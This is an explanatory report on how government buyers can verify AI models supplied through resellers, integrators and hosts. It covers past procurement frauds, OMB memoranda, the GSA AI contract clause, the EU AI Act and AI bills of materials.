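A suspicious buyer can send a piece of steel or a chip to a laboratory, but Dennis Montgomery, a Nevada programmer, sold intelligence and military agencies software whose workings he kept secret. He said it could find messages to terrorists hidden in Al Jazeera broadcasts. Eric Lichtblau and James Risen reported in The New York Times in 2011 that the software's results led the American government to turn back transatlantic flights in late 2003. French airliners were affected, and French officials commissioned a study that concluded the technology was a fabrication.

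The newspaper reported that CIA officials also came to believe the software was fake, but apparently did not tell the military's Special Operations Command, another of Montgomery's customers. In 2006, co-workers told the FBI that he had doctored test results at presentations to officials. The Air Force still approved a $3 million deal in 2009. Montgomery and his associates obtained at least $20 million in government contracts. Secrecy protected the sales because each agency saw only its own dealings with him and could not easily ask the others.

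Montgomery maintained that the software worked and sued Risen for defamation over a book that repeated the story. He lost, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the result in 2017. He never produced the software in court, so he could not show that it did what he claimed. The agencies that paid for it could have demanded that proof at the start by testing the software on recordings they chose themselves, with Montgomery out of the room.

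A current dispute concerns Rhombus Power, which sells AI for predicting world events. In *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a watchdog group, alleges that retired generals and defence officials helped sell the firm's tools to the military, and that the sales pitch "didn't always match reality". Federal News Network interviewed the reporter, Kyle Rempfer, in *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026), published on November 23. These are journalists' allegations, and whether the company misled military commands remains unresolved.

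The company describes its record very differently. According to Fortune (2024), Rhombus used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance and with 80% certainty, for a government client. A Defense Intelligence Agency official also credited the firm's AI with saving many hours of work in a 2019 operation.

Even if the forecast was as described, one success is little evidence that the software is accurate. A firm that issues many warnings will sometimes be right, and American officials were already worried about Russian troop movements in the autumn of 2021. A buyer would need a dated list of every forecast the system made, including those that proved wrong, and its own analysts' results on the same questions. About four in five of the events that the system gave an 80% chance should have happened. The buyer has to store each forecast on the day it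 arrives, because a vendor that draws up the list afterwards can leave out the misses.

False paperwork is also becoming easier to produce. In *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents*, Robles (2026) reported in August on an appeals board's finding. This is one case, and the board found only that the contractor may have used AI. A legal expert told Robles that the government is "fully unprepared for how bad" such fraud will get. Sapa's staff needed correction fluid and a filing cabinet to produce false paperwork, whereas a language model can write a plausible safety-test report, with tables of results, in minutes. An agency should therefore give little weight to how professional a report looks, and get it directly from whoever ran the tests.

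### Applying the lessons to AI

After the Sapa case, NASA's director for launch services, Jim Norman, said that NASA "is not able to retest every single component". Retesting a small random sample will usually catch common faults, though. If half of a foundry's castings are bad, as roughly half of Bradken's may have been, retesting five at random gives the buyer about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of finding at least one bad casting. This assumes that the retest is reliable and that the result goes straight to the buyer. Rare faults take many more retests; if one item in a hundred is bad, the buyer needs about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one.

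Retesting an AI model is easier in one way, because questioning it does not use it up as a tensile test does a metal sample. But a casting stays the same after it passes, while a host can change the model behind a login within minutes. The host could also learn to recognise the agency's test account and send only that account's requests to the genuine Model A. Balius's technicians had to remember to slow the machine down before an audit, but a host could automate the equivalent. Retests of a hosted model therefore have to resemble ordinary casework and continue after acceptance.

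The Sapa investigation also depended on somebody having kept the original forms, with their coloured ink, and metal that NASA could test years later. An agency that receives a model's weights can keep better evidence by storing an exact copy and using a checksum to detect any change. Years later, an investigator can run that copy on a disputed pay slip, although reproducing the original answer also requires the same prompt, documents and settings.

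An agency that uses a hosted model has no such sample. It can keep its questions and the answers as evidence of how the system behaved, but it can't ask the old model new questions once the host has replaced it. The Glory investigators were in a similar position, with telemetry but no rocket. The agency could ask the developer or the host to preserve the old version, but that works only if a contract already required it, and the agency would still have to trust that the preserved version is the one it used.

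Tracing a chip to its maker helps a buyer judge its quality, because counterfeit chips are usually worse than real ones. But anyone who has a model's weights can copy them perfectly, and a perfect copy from an unknown website works as well as one from the developer. For an open-weight model, an agency can compare its file's checksum with the one the developer published. If they match, it hardly matters how many resellers handled the file. A match does not show that the developer's original was safe, or that the server is running only that file.

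For a hosted, closed model, an authorised-dealer rule would keep out sellers with no right to offer the model, but it would not stop an authorised integrator from sending half of the benefits agency's requests to a cheaper model. Aksoy had to buy, disguise and ship each fake router, and customs officers could seize them on the way. A dishonest integrator can switch models by editing one line of configuration, with no shipment for customs to seize. That edit affects every caseworker at once, whereas a counterfeit router affects one network.

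The fewer people a fraud needs, the less likely one of them is to report it. Balius supervised more than 20 technicians over the years, and at least one of them complained in writing. Changing a model's routing might take only one engineer. However, software companies usually log who changed which setting and when, and investigators can demand those logs if the contract or a court requires the company to keep them.

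Insiders exposed Bradken's fraud and could have exposed Sapa's much earlier. In both Sapa cases the employee went to a manager, and the complaint never left the company. Federal law prohibits defence contractors and their subcontractors from punishing employees who report fraud to an inspector general, but an engineer at a cloud host three contracts away may not know which agency uses the model or whom to call. The benefits agency could require every firm in the chain to give its engineers the name of the government customer and the number of the inspector general's hotline.

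## What must a seller tell the government about the model?

What a seller must disclose about an AI model depends mostly on the contract, because AI has no standard comparable to the Navy specification that determined what Bradken had to certify about its steel. Two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, influence what federal agencies ask for. Since October 2026, a GSA contract clause has added more detailed duties.

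### What the budget office requires agencies to ask

OMB issued M-25-22, its memorandum on buying AI, in April 2025. It does not cover national security systems, or AI inside a common commercial product such as a word processor. Under the memorandum, agencies must favour American AI, protect government data, avoid becoming dependent on one vendor, and write contracts that let them test and monitor what they buy. Vendors should notify the agency before adding new AI features to a service, and agencies should consider requiring bidders to disclose uses of AI that the agency would not expect.

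M-26-04, from December 2025, requires more information about the model itself. It carries out an executive order against ideological bias in large language models (LLMs). An agency buying an LLM must at least get the acceptable-use policy, a model or system card (the developer's summary of how it built and tested the model), guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. The agency can also ask for additional items. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) lists some of them, including bias evaluations, benchmark scores and "third party modifications". For the last item, a vendor that did not develop the LLM discloses any controls it has added to modify the model's output.

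That item comes closer than anything else in either memorandum to addressing intermediaries, but it covers less than it seems to. In the benefits-document purchase, the integrator's system prompt and filters are clearly controls. Quantization also changes the output, but only as a side effect of saving money, so an integrator could believe in good faith that it didn't have to disclose the quantization. The vendor in that purchase is the reseller, which changed nothing and could truthfully answer "none" if the agency asked only about its own modifications. The agency therefore has to ask about changes made by every firm in the chain.

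Both memoranda bind agencies, so a seller must provide the information only if the agency requests it in its solicitation or contract. Fox Rothschild advised contractors to demand from LLM developers the same documentation that the contractors would now have to give the government. A large integrator may get it, but a developer will probably just send a small reseller a link to its website.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

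GSA's clause 552.239-7001 turns many of these requests into contract duties. GSA circulated a first draft in January 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026), and a fuller one in March. Industry objected strongly, and GSA published a much revised draft in June. The final text appeared in memorandum RGO-2026-01 at the end of September and took effect on October 19.

The table compares the versions. It relies on the March text, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), and on *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), which compares the two drafts. For the final text, it relies on *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

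| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Contractor supplies AI or uses it in the work | An LLM processes government data, with exceptions for common products and incidental uses | Government buys a product in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Whom it reaches | Anyone who provides, operates or licenses the AI | Four roles, each with its own flow-down clause | Subcontractors that work on the LLM and handle government data |
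| Prime contractor's duty | Answer for those firms' compliance | Exercise due diligence in choosing and overseeing them | Use best efforts to do that due diligence |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Use American LLMs as much as possible | Origin rules remain, with exceptions for some open models |
| Suspension by the government | Until problems are fixed | Until problems are fixed | At any time |
| Contractor's share of removal costs | Reasonable costs | Capped by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |

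The benefits assistant falls under the final clause because the agency is buying an LLM product and claimants' letters go into it. If a contractor's staff use Claude internally to write a report, and the government neither receives nor uses the tool, the clause is left out of the contract. But the duty to search for excluded suppliers still covers such internal tools.

The clause has limited legal reach. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its own purchasing regulation that stands until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers can choose whether to add it to existing contracts, although Wiley reported that GSA planned to include it in a November update of the Multiple Award Schedule. An agency that buys an AI system under its own contract rather than GSA's gets the clause's rights only if it writes them into that contract.

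### Can a firm vouch for a model it neither owns nor runs?

Most of the argument over the June draft was about what sellers must tell the government about the model. The draft would have made contractors certify, within 30 days of award, whether anyone had configured the LLM to comply with foreign laws or policies. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replied that commercial developers don't usually share this information with their customers. GSA had also given the clause precedence over conflicting commercial terms. That makes a contractor liable for not having the answers but, as the Coalition pointed out, doesn't help it get them from the developer. The Coalition asked for a safe harbour so that a contractor would not be in breach when a developer refused to cooperate.

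Palantir went further and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quotes Palantir's complaint that holding a platform provider responsible for "every aspect" of a third party's AI is irrational. Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models, objected that a company that posts its weights online can't accept contract duties, because it may never receive government data or even learn that a government contractor has downloaded the model. The software trade group BSA wanted GSA to limit how far the clause applied to LLM service providers and operators.

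Each of these objections is reasonable from the objector's position. But if GSA had accepted all of them, an agency using an open-weight model on a third-party platform could have been left with no firm answerable for the model.

The objection is strongest for facts that only the developer knows, such as what went into the training data, and much weaker for facts about the delivery. An integrator knows which model its software calls, whether it has fine-tuned that model and what happens when a filter blocks a request, and it can put this in writing without the developer's cooperation. It can also test a model it did not build, and choose a different one if the developer won't answer questions. Similarly, the shipbuilders that bought steel from Bradken could have retested some of it, even though they did not make it.

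GSA mostly gave way in the final clause, which requires "best efforts" at due diligence. The contractor must try hard but is not in breach merely because a developer stays silent. The June draft would have required notice within 72 hours of any known failure to comply, however trivial, but the final clause limits this to material violations. According to Wiley, contractors show compliance through flow-down terms, attestations from subcontractors and a record of their own due diligence. A contractor could assemble all of these documents without anyone having examined the model.

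The clause is also harder on small firms, because reading such a long clause and collecting attestations costs about as much for a small order as for a large one. PSC (2026), which represents services contractors, wanted the clause phased in and warned of disproportionate burdens. The cap on removal costs helps, but a small reseller could still be badly hurt. On a $400,000 order, the 25% cap is $100,000, while a reseller with a 5% margin would earn only $20,000.

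### Why the clause may miss the developer

The most important change for verification is to the definition of a subcontractor, which is now a firm that supplies something for the contract and also processes, transmits or handles government data. The final clause broadly adopts Nvidia's argument that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

This makes sense for a clause about safeguarding data, but it is awkward for a service like Amazon Bedrock, where the developers of most models never see the customer's requests. They apparently handle no government data and so would not be subcontractors. The flow-down would reach AWS and the integrator but not the developer, the one firm that knows how the model was trained and which earlier models went into it. The agency could still request the developer's public documentation through its contractor, but it would probably have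 to arrange separately for the developer to confirm anything specific, such as whether a version was ever released.

### Fully open and open-weight models

The final clause defines fully open models and open-weight models separately. A fully open model's architecture, weights, training code, and training and testing datasets are all available for public inspection. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, releases its OLMo models in roughly this way. With an open-weight model, the weights are public but the training code and data are not. DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama are open-weight.

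The rules on origin, ownership and foreign control treat fully open models and open-weight models differently. Prime contractors need not pass those rules down for fully open models or other open-source components of an LLM, but Will notes that open-weight models get no such exception. A developer that only posts files online handles no government data, so the firm most likely to receive the rules is the one hosting the open-weight model for the government. That firm chose the weights, so it is at least a reasonable one to ask where they came from.

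There is a reasonable case for treating models with public training data differently from those with only public weights. Outsiders can search public data for planted material or another model's answers, but they can learn little from reading a file of weights. Publishing the data does not prove that it produced the published weights, however. Checking that directly would require repeating the training, which is expensive for a large model and may not produce exactly the same weights. A reseller can also quantize or fine-tune a fully open model as easily as any other, and the published data then no longer describes everything that shaped the delivered model.

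### What the clause covers, claim by claim

The clause's rules on records give some help in verifying identity, meaning which model is answering. The March draft required every system that used intermediate steps to summarize its routing decisions and the reasons for them. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains that the final clause has a similar duty, but only to the extent that the system performs and records those functions. If the capability does not exist when the contract starts, the contractor can use best efforts to develop it and offer an interim arrangement. For the benefits assistant, such a record could show that a filter had sent a question about a medical letter to the substitute model. But the integrator produces the record, so if it were secretly using a cheaper model, it could log the expensive one.

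The clause covers lineage mainly through its rules on foreign control, which are a poor substitute for a list of parent models. For example, Perplexity, an American company, made and controls R1 1776, but it fine-tuned the model from DeepSeek's R1, so most of the weights came from China. M-25-22 describes American AI as developed and produced in the United States, and lawyers could argue either way about whether R1 1776 qualifies. Asking which models and outputs went into a model is more useful than asking whether its supplier is American. A bill of materials is the usual place to record this information.

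For testing, the benefits agency can request the supplier's documents or run its own tests. The documents would not show whether the assistant can read a pay slip. The March draft asked for "existing commercial documentation", which typically describes the model as its developer released it, and the June draft added an exception for trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Much of the paperwork also concerns political bias. The final clause drops most of the language about "unbiased AI principles" but still requires contractors to provide related documents and testing methods on request, according to Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026).

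The government's right to test the system itself is more useful. It can run its own automated benchmarks on the system as deployed and configured for its users, so the results reflect the integrator's prompt, documents and any quantization. Pullin and colleagues note that under the June draft the government could test unannounced and keep its questions secret unless it relied on the results to take action against the contractor. The tests can cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chooses. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Will that she does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. A contractor can't know either, and because the government may suspend the system whenever it likes, such a vague criterion gives officials a lot of discretion.

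The March draft required contractors to provide the tools for these tests, but the final clause requires only best efforts to do so. Either way, the agency tests the product through a route the contractor builds, so it should also send some of its test questions through the caseworkers' ordinary login.

### Notice when the model changes

The most detailed requirements cover changes to the model, and they have many qualifications. A contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that makes answers less truthful, degrades performance, weakens safeguards or increases bias. It must describe the change, its purpose, how it evaluated the change and any harm it found.

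The seven days start when the contractor identifies the problem. Suppose the cloud host quantizes Model A on June 1 and its answers about tenancy get worse. If the integrator notices on June 20, it should notify the agency by June 27. If the integrator never tests tenancy answers, it owes no notice because it hasn't identified a problem. A careful integrator will therefore report more problems than a careless one, and a contracting officer who counts notices could easily conclude that the careful one is doing worse work. Notice is also required only if the change makes something worse, so an integrator that swaps Model A for a rival of equal quality may not have to report the swap under this provision.

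Both drafts would have required 30 days' notice before such a swap. GSA's March draft would have made contractors disclose all the AI systems they used and give notice before changing what they had disclosed. The June draft would have required notice before adding, replacing or materially changing any LLM or service provider. Neither Zava nor Will mentions such a notice in describing the final clause. An agency that wants notice should require it in the order, along with the exact name and version of each model.

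Before a contractor discontinues or replaces a model, the clause requires it to make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company controls the model's retirement, as will normally be the case when an agency buys through an intermediary, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and use best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available.

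How well this works depends on how much notice the company at the top of the chain gives. Zava cites the example of Anthropic, which announced on September 30, 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. Had the clause already applied, a contractor that received the email that day would have had until October 7 to forward it, leaving the agency almost eight weeks to test the replacement. Microsoft may announce a new default version only two weeks ahead. Under the same rule, a contractor that used its full five business days would leave the agency about one week, less than half the trial period for a minor version. If the notice goes to a subcontractor first, the agency also needs a deadline for the subcontractor to forward it.

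When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and custom developments, including fine-tuned weights and every backup, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. This protects claimants' privacy but could also destroy evidence. If a fine-tuned model misreads a claimant's pay slip and she appeals a year after the deletion, nobody can rerun that model. The agency therefore has to decide before closeout whether to take a copy or order the contractor to keep one.

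### Defence purchases

The Pentagon's contracts follow different rules. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and to apply it to contractors. The framework must cover supply-chain risks such as tampered training data. Section 1532 requires the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its backer, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and restricts contractors' use of it.

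Neither section creates a general duty to state which models a product was made from. But a contractor can't be sure it is obeying the ban in Section 1532 without knowing which earlier models its product derives from. If the Pentagon turns the framework into contract terms, it could add them to the revised regulations on information security and supply chains that its class deviation *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) tells contracting officers to use.

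### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places a disclosure duty on the developer, which the GSA clause may fail to reach. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems, and must keep it up to date. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the architecture, the number of parameters, the licence, the permitted uses and information about the type and origin of the training data. The duty applies even if the integrator has no bargaining power, which addresses much of the Coalition's complaint.

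Article 53 has applied to new models since August 2025. Models released before then have until August 2, 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice commit to using a standard documentation form. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. To qualify, the developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, but need not publish the training data. Many models that GSA would call open-weight can therefore qualify, and their integrators may receive less information than integrators of closed models.

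The information integrators pass on can be limited. DataRobot, for example, sells a platform that offers other companies' models. Under the heading "GPAI Downstream Information" (GPAI is general-purpose AI) in DataRobot's *AI Policy*, the technical documentation entries for the Claude models are links to Anthropic's public web pages. Those pages describe what Anthropic released, so an agency would still have to ask DataRobot about any changes made on its platform.

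Article 25 concerns high-risk systems, which include AI used to judge eligibility for public benefits. The benefits assistant might qualify, depending on how much its answers influence decisions. The company responsible for a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers covering the information, technical access and help it needs to comply with the Act. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modifies it, takes over the original provider's responsibilities. A reseller that relabels the assistant as its own product could therefore become responsible for the assistant's compliance.

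These high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as public benefits. A public body signing a multi-year contract should ask for the Article 25 information now, since the duty is likely to begin during the contract.

European public buyers can also use model contract clauses for AI, which a Commission-supported group of procurement specialists updated in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to provide technical documentation and instructions, keep them current, and submit to audits by the buyer. A lighter version is for all other systems. The clauses are voluntary and cover only matters specific to AI, so buyers have to write their own terms on payment, liability and acceptance, including which tests a delivery must pass before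 the agency pays for it.

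## What does a bill of materials for an AI system show?

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Programmers build most products largely from other people's code, and buyers rarely know whose. In the benefits assistant, for instance, the integrator probably used a free library to open PDF files, and that library might rely on another to unpack images.

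CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) calls for each component's name, version, producer, licence, at least one identifier used in databases, and its relationships to other components. A program can use those relationships to draw the whole dependency tree, from the assistant to the PDF library to the image library.

The list should also give a cryptographic hash of each component, which is a short string computed from the file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 algorithm produces a string of 64 characters, whatever the file's size. Running the same algorithm on the same file always produces the same string, while changing one letter in the file produces a completely different one. A good algorithm also makes it practically impossible to construct another file with the same hash. If the agency hashes the PDF library on its own server and the result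 matches the list, it has the file that the list describes.

Suppose researchers discover that a certain version of the image library lets a malicious file take over a computer. An agency that holds SBOMs for its products can search them for that name and version and learn within minutes which products may be affected, instead of writing to every supplier and waiting for replies. A supplier may then issue a security advisory explaining that its product never uses the faulty function, which saves the agency an urgent repair.

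A search that finds nothing is useful only if the list is complete. The first American guidance, in 2021, called for only top-level dependencies, so a list for the assistant could have included the PDF library but left out the image library. The 2026 version calls for every component at every level.

### How American practice changed between 2021 and 2026

Executive Order 14028 of May 12, 2021 asked federal agencies to require machine-readable software bills of materials (SBOMs) in applicable purchases, according to Application Security Standards' *SBOM Executive Order*. Two months later, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the first minimum elements for an SBOM.

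OMB instead required agencies, under memoranda M-22-18 and M-23-16, to obtain a self-attestation, a signed statement from the software's producer that it followed secure development practices. CISA wrote a "Common Form" for these statements, which the government put into use in 2024. The form covered how a company worked but didn't list what was in its product, so it would not have helped anyone find a vulnerable library.

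On January 23, 2026, OMB withdrew both memoranda. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) calls the old system "unproven and burdensome" and says it ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. They may keep using the form, and their contracts may require vendors to provide a current SBOM on request, but neither is mandatory. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts that this ad hoc approach will create more uncertainty for companies that sell to the government. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, requires manufacturers of digital products to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

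CISA and 17 American and foreign partners published the new minimum elements in July 2026. These create no new legal requirements either, but two of the changes help a government that buys through intermediaries. The 2021 list had a "Supplier Name" field, which proved ambiguous when a distributor was involved, because a reseller could plausibly have entered its own name. The new field, "Component Producer", identifies whoever created the component.

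Whoever writes the list must also say whether a missing item is unknown or deliberately withheld. The searches for Claude and DeepSeek had no such rule, so a firm with no information could report nothing.

### The seven groups in the G7 list

The 2026 minimum elements apply to AI because AI is software, but they add no fields for models or training data. *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published in May 2026, includes such fields. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries wrote it with the European Commission. Its 50 fields are voluntary and supplement the ordinary SBOM.

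| Group | Fields | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the list, when and with what tool; a digital signature; which components include or derive from others |
| System-level properties | 9 | The system's name, producer, version and components; how data moves between them and to outside services |
| Models | 13 | Name, version, producer, hash, licence, architecture, training methods, limitations, lineage |
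| Datasets | 10 | Contents, origin, hash, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system; a link to a list of the hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Filters and other controls, certifications, known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results; operating figures such as uptime |

A base model should appear under "Model description", a free-text field for capabilities, limitations and lineage. Lineage includes any model that the supplier fine-tuned or distilled. Because lineage has no field of its own, a supplier could describe the capabilities, leave out the parent model and still appear to have filled in the form. Two other fields make the parent model harder to leave out. One records that a component is "largely derived" from another, and the other, "Model producer", can name several companies, including the one that did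 the fine-tuning. An honest entry for R1 1776 would therefore name both Perplexity and DeepSeek, and an agency searching for "DeepSeek" would find it.

Fine-tuning belongs under "Model training properties", but the entry can be a link to existing documentation. If the integrator fine-tunes Model A and links to the developer's model card, the card will describe the developer's training but not the integrator's fine-tuning.

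The dataset fields record whether a dataset was used for pre-training, fine-tuning or evaluation, and where it came from. For synthetic data, they also cover how the supplier made it. A supplier that trained its model on DeepSeek's answers should disclose that here, which would help with the case the DHS order left unclear.

A bill of materials has no field for several of the changes an intermediary can make, including changes to the system prompt and quantization. Quantization does change the hash, though, and a supplier might mention it under the model's properties. The data-flow field covers connections to outside services but doesn't specifically include the rules that decide which model gets a request. The list also might not show that DeepSeek wrote some of the product's code. The performance fields cover resistance to attack and things like speed, so an agency with a complete list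 still wouldn't know whether the assistant can read a pay slip.

### An entry for the benefits assistant

Here is part of a list that the integrator might deliver. All the entries are invented.

| Item | Entry | What the agency can check for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The integrator, with digital signature | That the integrator signed the list and nobody has altered it since |
| Main model | Model A, version 2.1; hash unknown | That the developer released a version 2.1 |
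| Substitute model | Model B, version 1.4, for requests that a filter blocks; hash unknown | That such a version exists |
| Translation model | Model C-Letters, by a subcontractor; fine-tuned from the open-weight Model C; hash given | Whether a copy it receives has that hash |
| Fine-tuning data | 12,000 letters with translations; source of translations withheld | Nothing |
| Reference documents | Benefits manual, 2026 edition; hash given | Whether the file matches, and whether the edition is current |

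The offer had said only "built on Model A". The agency learns from the list that three models may handle a claimant's letter, and that one of them comes from a subcontractor it had perhaps never heard of. If the government excluded Model C's developer, one search would show that the assistant was affected. The agency would also know to ask about the information marked "withheld", because the subcontractor may have used another company's model to write the translations.

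The agency still has to trust the integrator on the most important points. The hash of Model A is "unknown" because the integrator only sends requests to the cloud host and never had the weights file. The G7 guidance tells authors to write "unknown" in this situation, which makes the entry for the most important component the hardest to check. The agency also can't confirm from the list that Model C is the parent of the translation model, because fine-tuning gives the file a new hash that doesn't match any hash Model C's developer has published. And it can't rule out a fourth model that the integrator forgot or concealed.

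### What vendors wrote when governments asked

We have little evidence yet about how suppliers fill in AI bills of materials, but there is a good study of a similar disclosure form. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, mostly state and local, asks AI vendors to complete a FactSheet of 23 open-ended questions about their system, its training data and its performance. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people from vendors and ten public officials, and examined 39 completed FactSheets. Two researchers independently scored the answers from 1 (minimal) to 3 (substantive), using a published rubric, and settled disagreements by discussion.

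Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score on that. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote that its data was "collected with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images", without saying of what. Twenty-one FactSheets gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. Vendors that gave numbers often said little about the test. None had used a public dataset, so an official could not have compared two products.

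Many vendors treated the FactSheet as advertising, partly because the Coalition publishes completed ones in a searchable registry. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Another answered the question about performance by reporting how much time its software saved on writing reports. Officials wanted different things from the form. Some asked about training data and bias, while one said, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know only whether the system solved the problem. The Coalition's reviewers mostly checked that forms were complete, so each government had to judge the answers itself.

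The FactSheet was more useful to officials when they used it to start a conversation with the vendor. When a vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review, an official could ask who did the reviewing and how. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend this use and advise the Coalition not to certify products on the FactSheet alone.

Vendors that had built on models such as GPT-4 explained that they could not describe the training data because they had no access to information about it. Others feared public-records requests, and one warned that its answers "could get right into your competitor's hands". These companies had chosen to take part in a disclosure scheme, so vendors in general may well disclose less.

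A bill of materials should work somewhat better than the FactSheet, because suppliers can't put advertising in a field for a version number. But "Model description" and several of the dataset fields are as open-ended as the FactSheet's questions, and those are the fields an agency would need to trace lineage. Suppliers will probably fill them in much as they filled in the FactSheet unless a contract specifies what counts as an answer.

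### Why suppliers do or don't make these lists

In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) blame the shortage of AI bills of materials mainly on the lack of an agreed minimum for what they should contain. A supplier that doesn't know what customers will ask for may collect too little, or spend money on information nobody uses. If every customer then wants a different list, the supplier has to prepare much the same information several times. Companies that make software for producing the lists don't know what to build either, and few customers insist on getting a list.

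Some suppliers keep bills of materials for their AI systems anyway, because a company that knows what is in its product can respond faster to security problems and choose its own suppliers more carefully. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep such lists internally already, possibly because it expects the government to demand them. The two main SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can now describe models and datasets, and several security companies sell tools that produce the lists.

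The memo objects that the G7 list's voluntary elements can't serve as a minimum, and that a field such as "security controls" is so open-ended that no two companies will complete it alike. Friedman led much of the federal government's work on SBOMs and wants a similar public process for AI, so he has a stake in the argument, but the complaint about vague fields is fair. The memo's own shorter list has a separate field for lineage. It also distinguishes the model's supplier (whoever the integrator got it from) from its origin (whoever created it), which is a clear improvement for a government buying through resellers.

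Friedman and Leiserson would at first require suppliers only to keep an inventory and answer questions about it. They would require a standard list once industry and government had agreed on one. Bynum (2026) proposes a stricter rule in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which she offered to the annual defence bill in June. It would forbid the Pentagon to sign or renew a contract involving AI unless the contractor first submitted a bill of materials, and the contractor would have to supply an updated one within 48 hours of a request. Many of the required fields match the memo's, but the amendment adds filter settings, the model configurations in use, and a history of who changed which component and why. Those additions would fill some of the gaps in the G7 list, but they would also make the bill of materials much more expensive to produce, especially for a small integrator.

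### Is the list only the seller's word?

The main objection is that a bill of materials is the seller's own statement, as Bradken's test certificates were. An integrator can digitally sign a false list. CISA explains that a signature shows who wrote the list and that nobody has altered it, and treats accuracy and completeness as separate problems outside the minimum elements.

An agency can sometimes check a bill of materials by comparing it with the product. This works fairly well for ordinary software that the agency installs itself, because scanning tools can detect components that the list omits. It also works for unmodified open-weight models, provided the agency gets the correct hash from the developer. If the hash and the file both come from the integrator, a match shows only that the file is the one the integrator listed. A mismatch doesn't prove that the weights differ, because saving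 the same weights in a different file format also changes the hash. The agency can't make this comparison for a hosted model because it doesn't have the file. Proving that the host is running a particular file takes special hardware or cryptography.

The other reply is that a list creates liability. Friedman and Leiserson point out that if a product differs from its bill of materials, the difference can be a breach of contract on its face, and that the laws on false claims may apply if the requirements are clear enough. A seller that wrote "Model A, version 2.1" and ran version 1.9 has much less room to argue than one that wrote only "built on Model A", a phrase whose meaning could be disputed for months. But somebody has to discover the difference first. Bradken's certificates were specific and legally binding, and the fraud still lasted for about 30 years. A dishonest seller can also write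 "unknown" in any awkward field, and the agency would have to prove that the seller knew the answer.

The objection is largely right about dishonest suppliers of hosted models. It is weaker against the lists as a whole, because much of what governments don't know about their AI is information nobody asked for. For example, if each firm had to complete a list before it got paid, a government would find an excluded model inside a subcontractor's translation tool without anybody verifying a hash.

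### Components that change daily

An SBOM for installed software stays correct until the next update. The operator of a hosted service may change it several times a day, and the customer may never notice. CISA wants a new SBOM for every version, but concedes that so many could overwhelm both the producer and the customer. It suggests customers could instead fetch snapshots automatically through an API. OMB advises agencies that ask a cloud platform for an SBOM to specify the "runtime production environment", which means the software actually running, not just what the programmers built.

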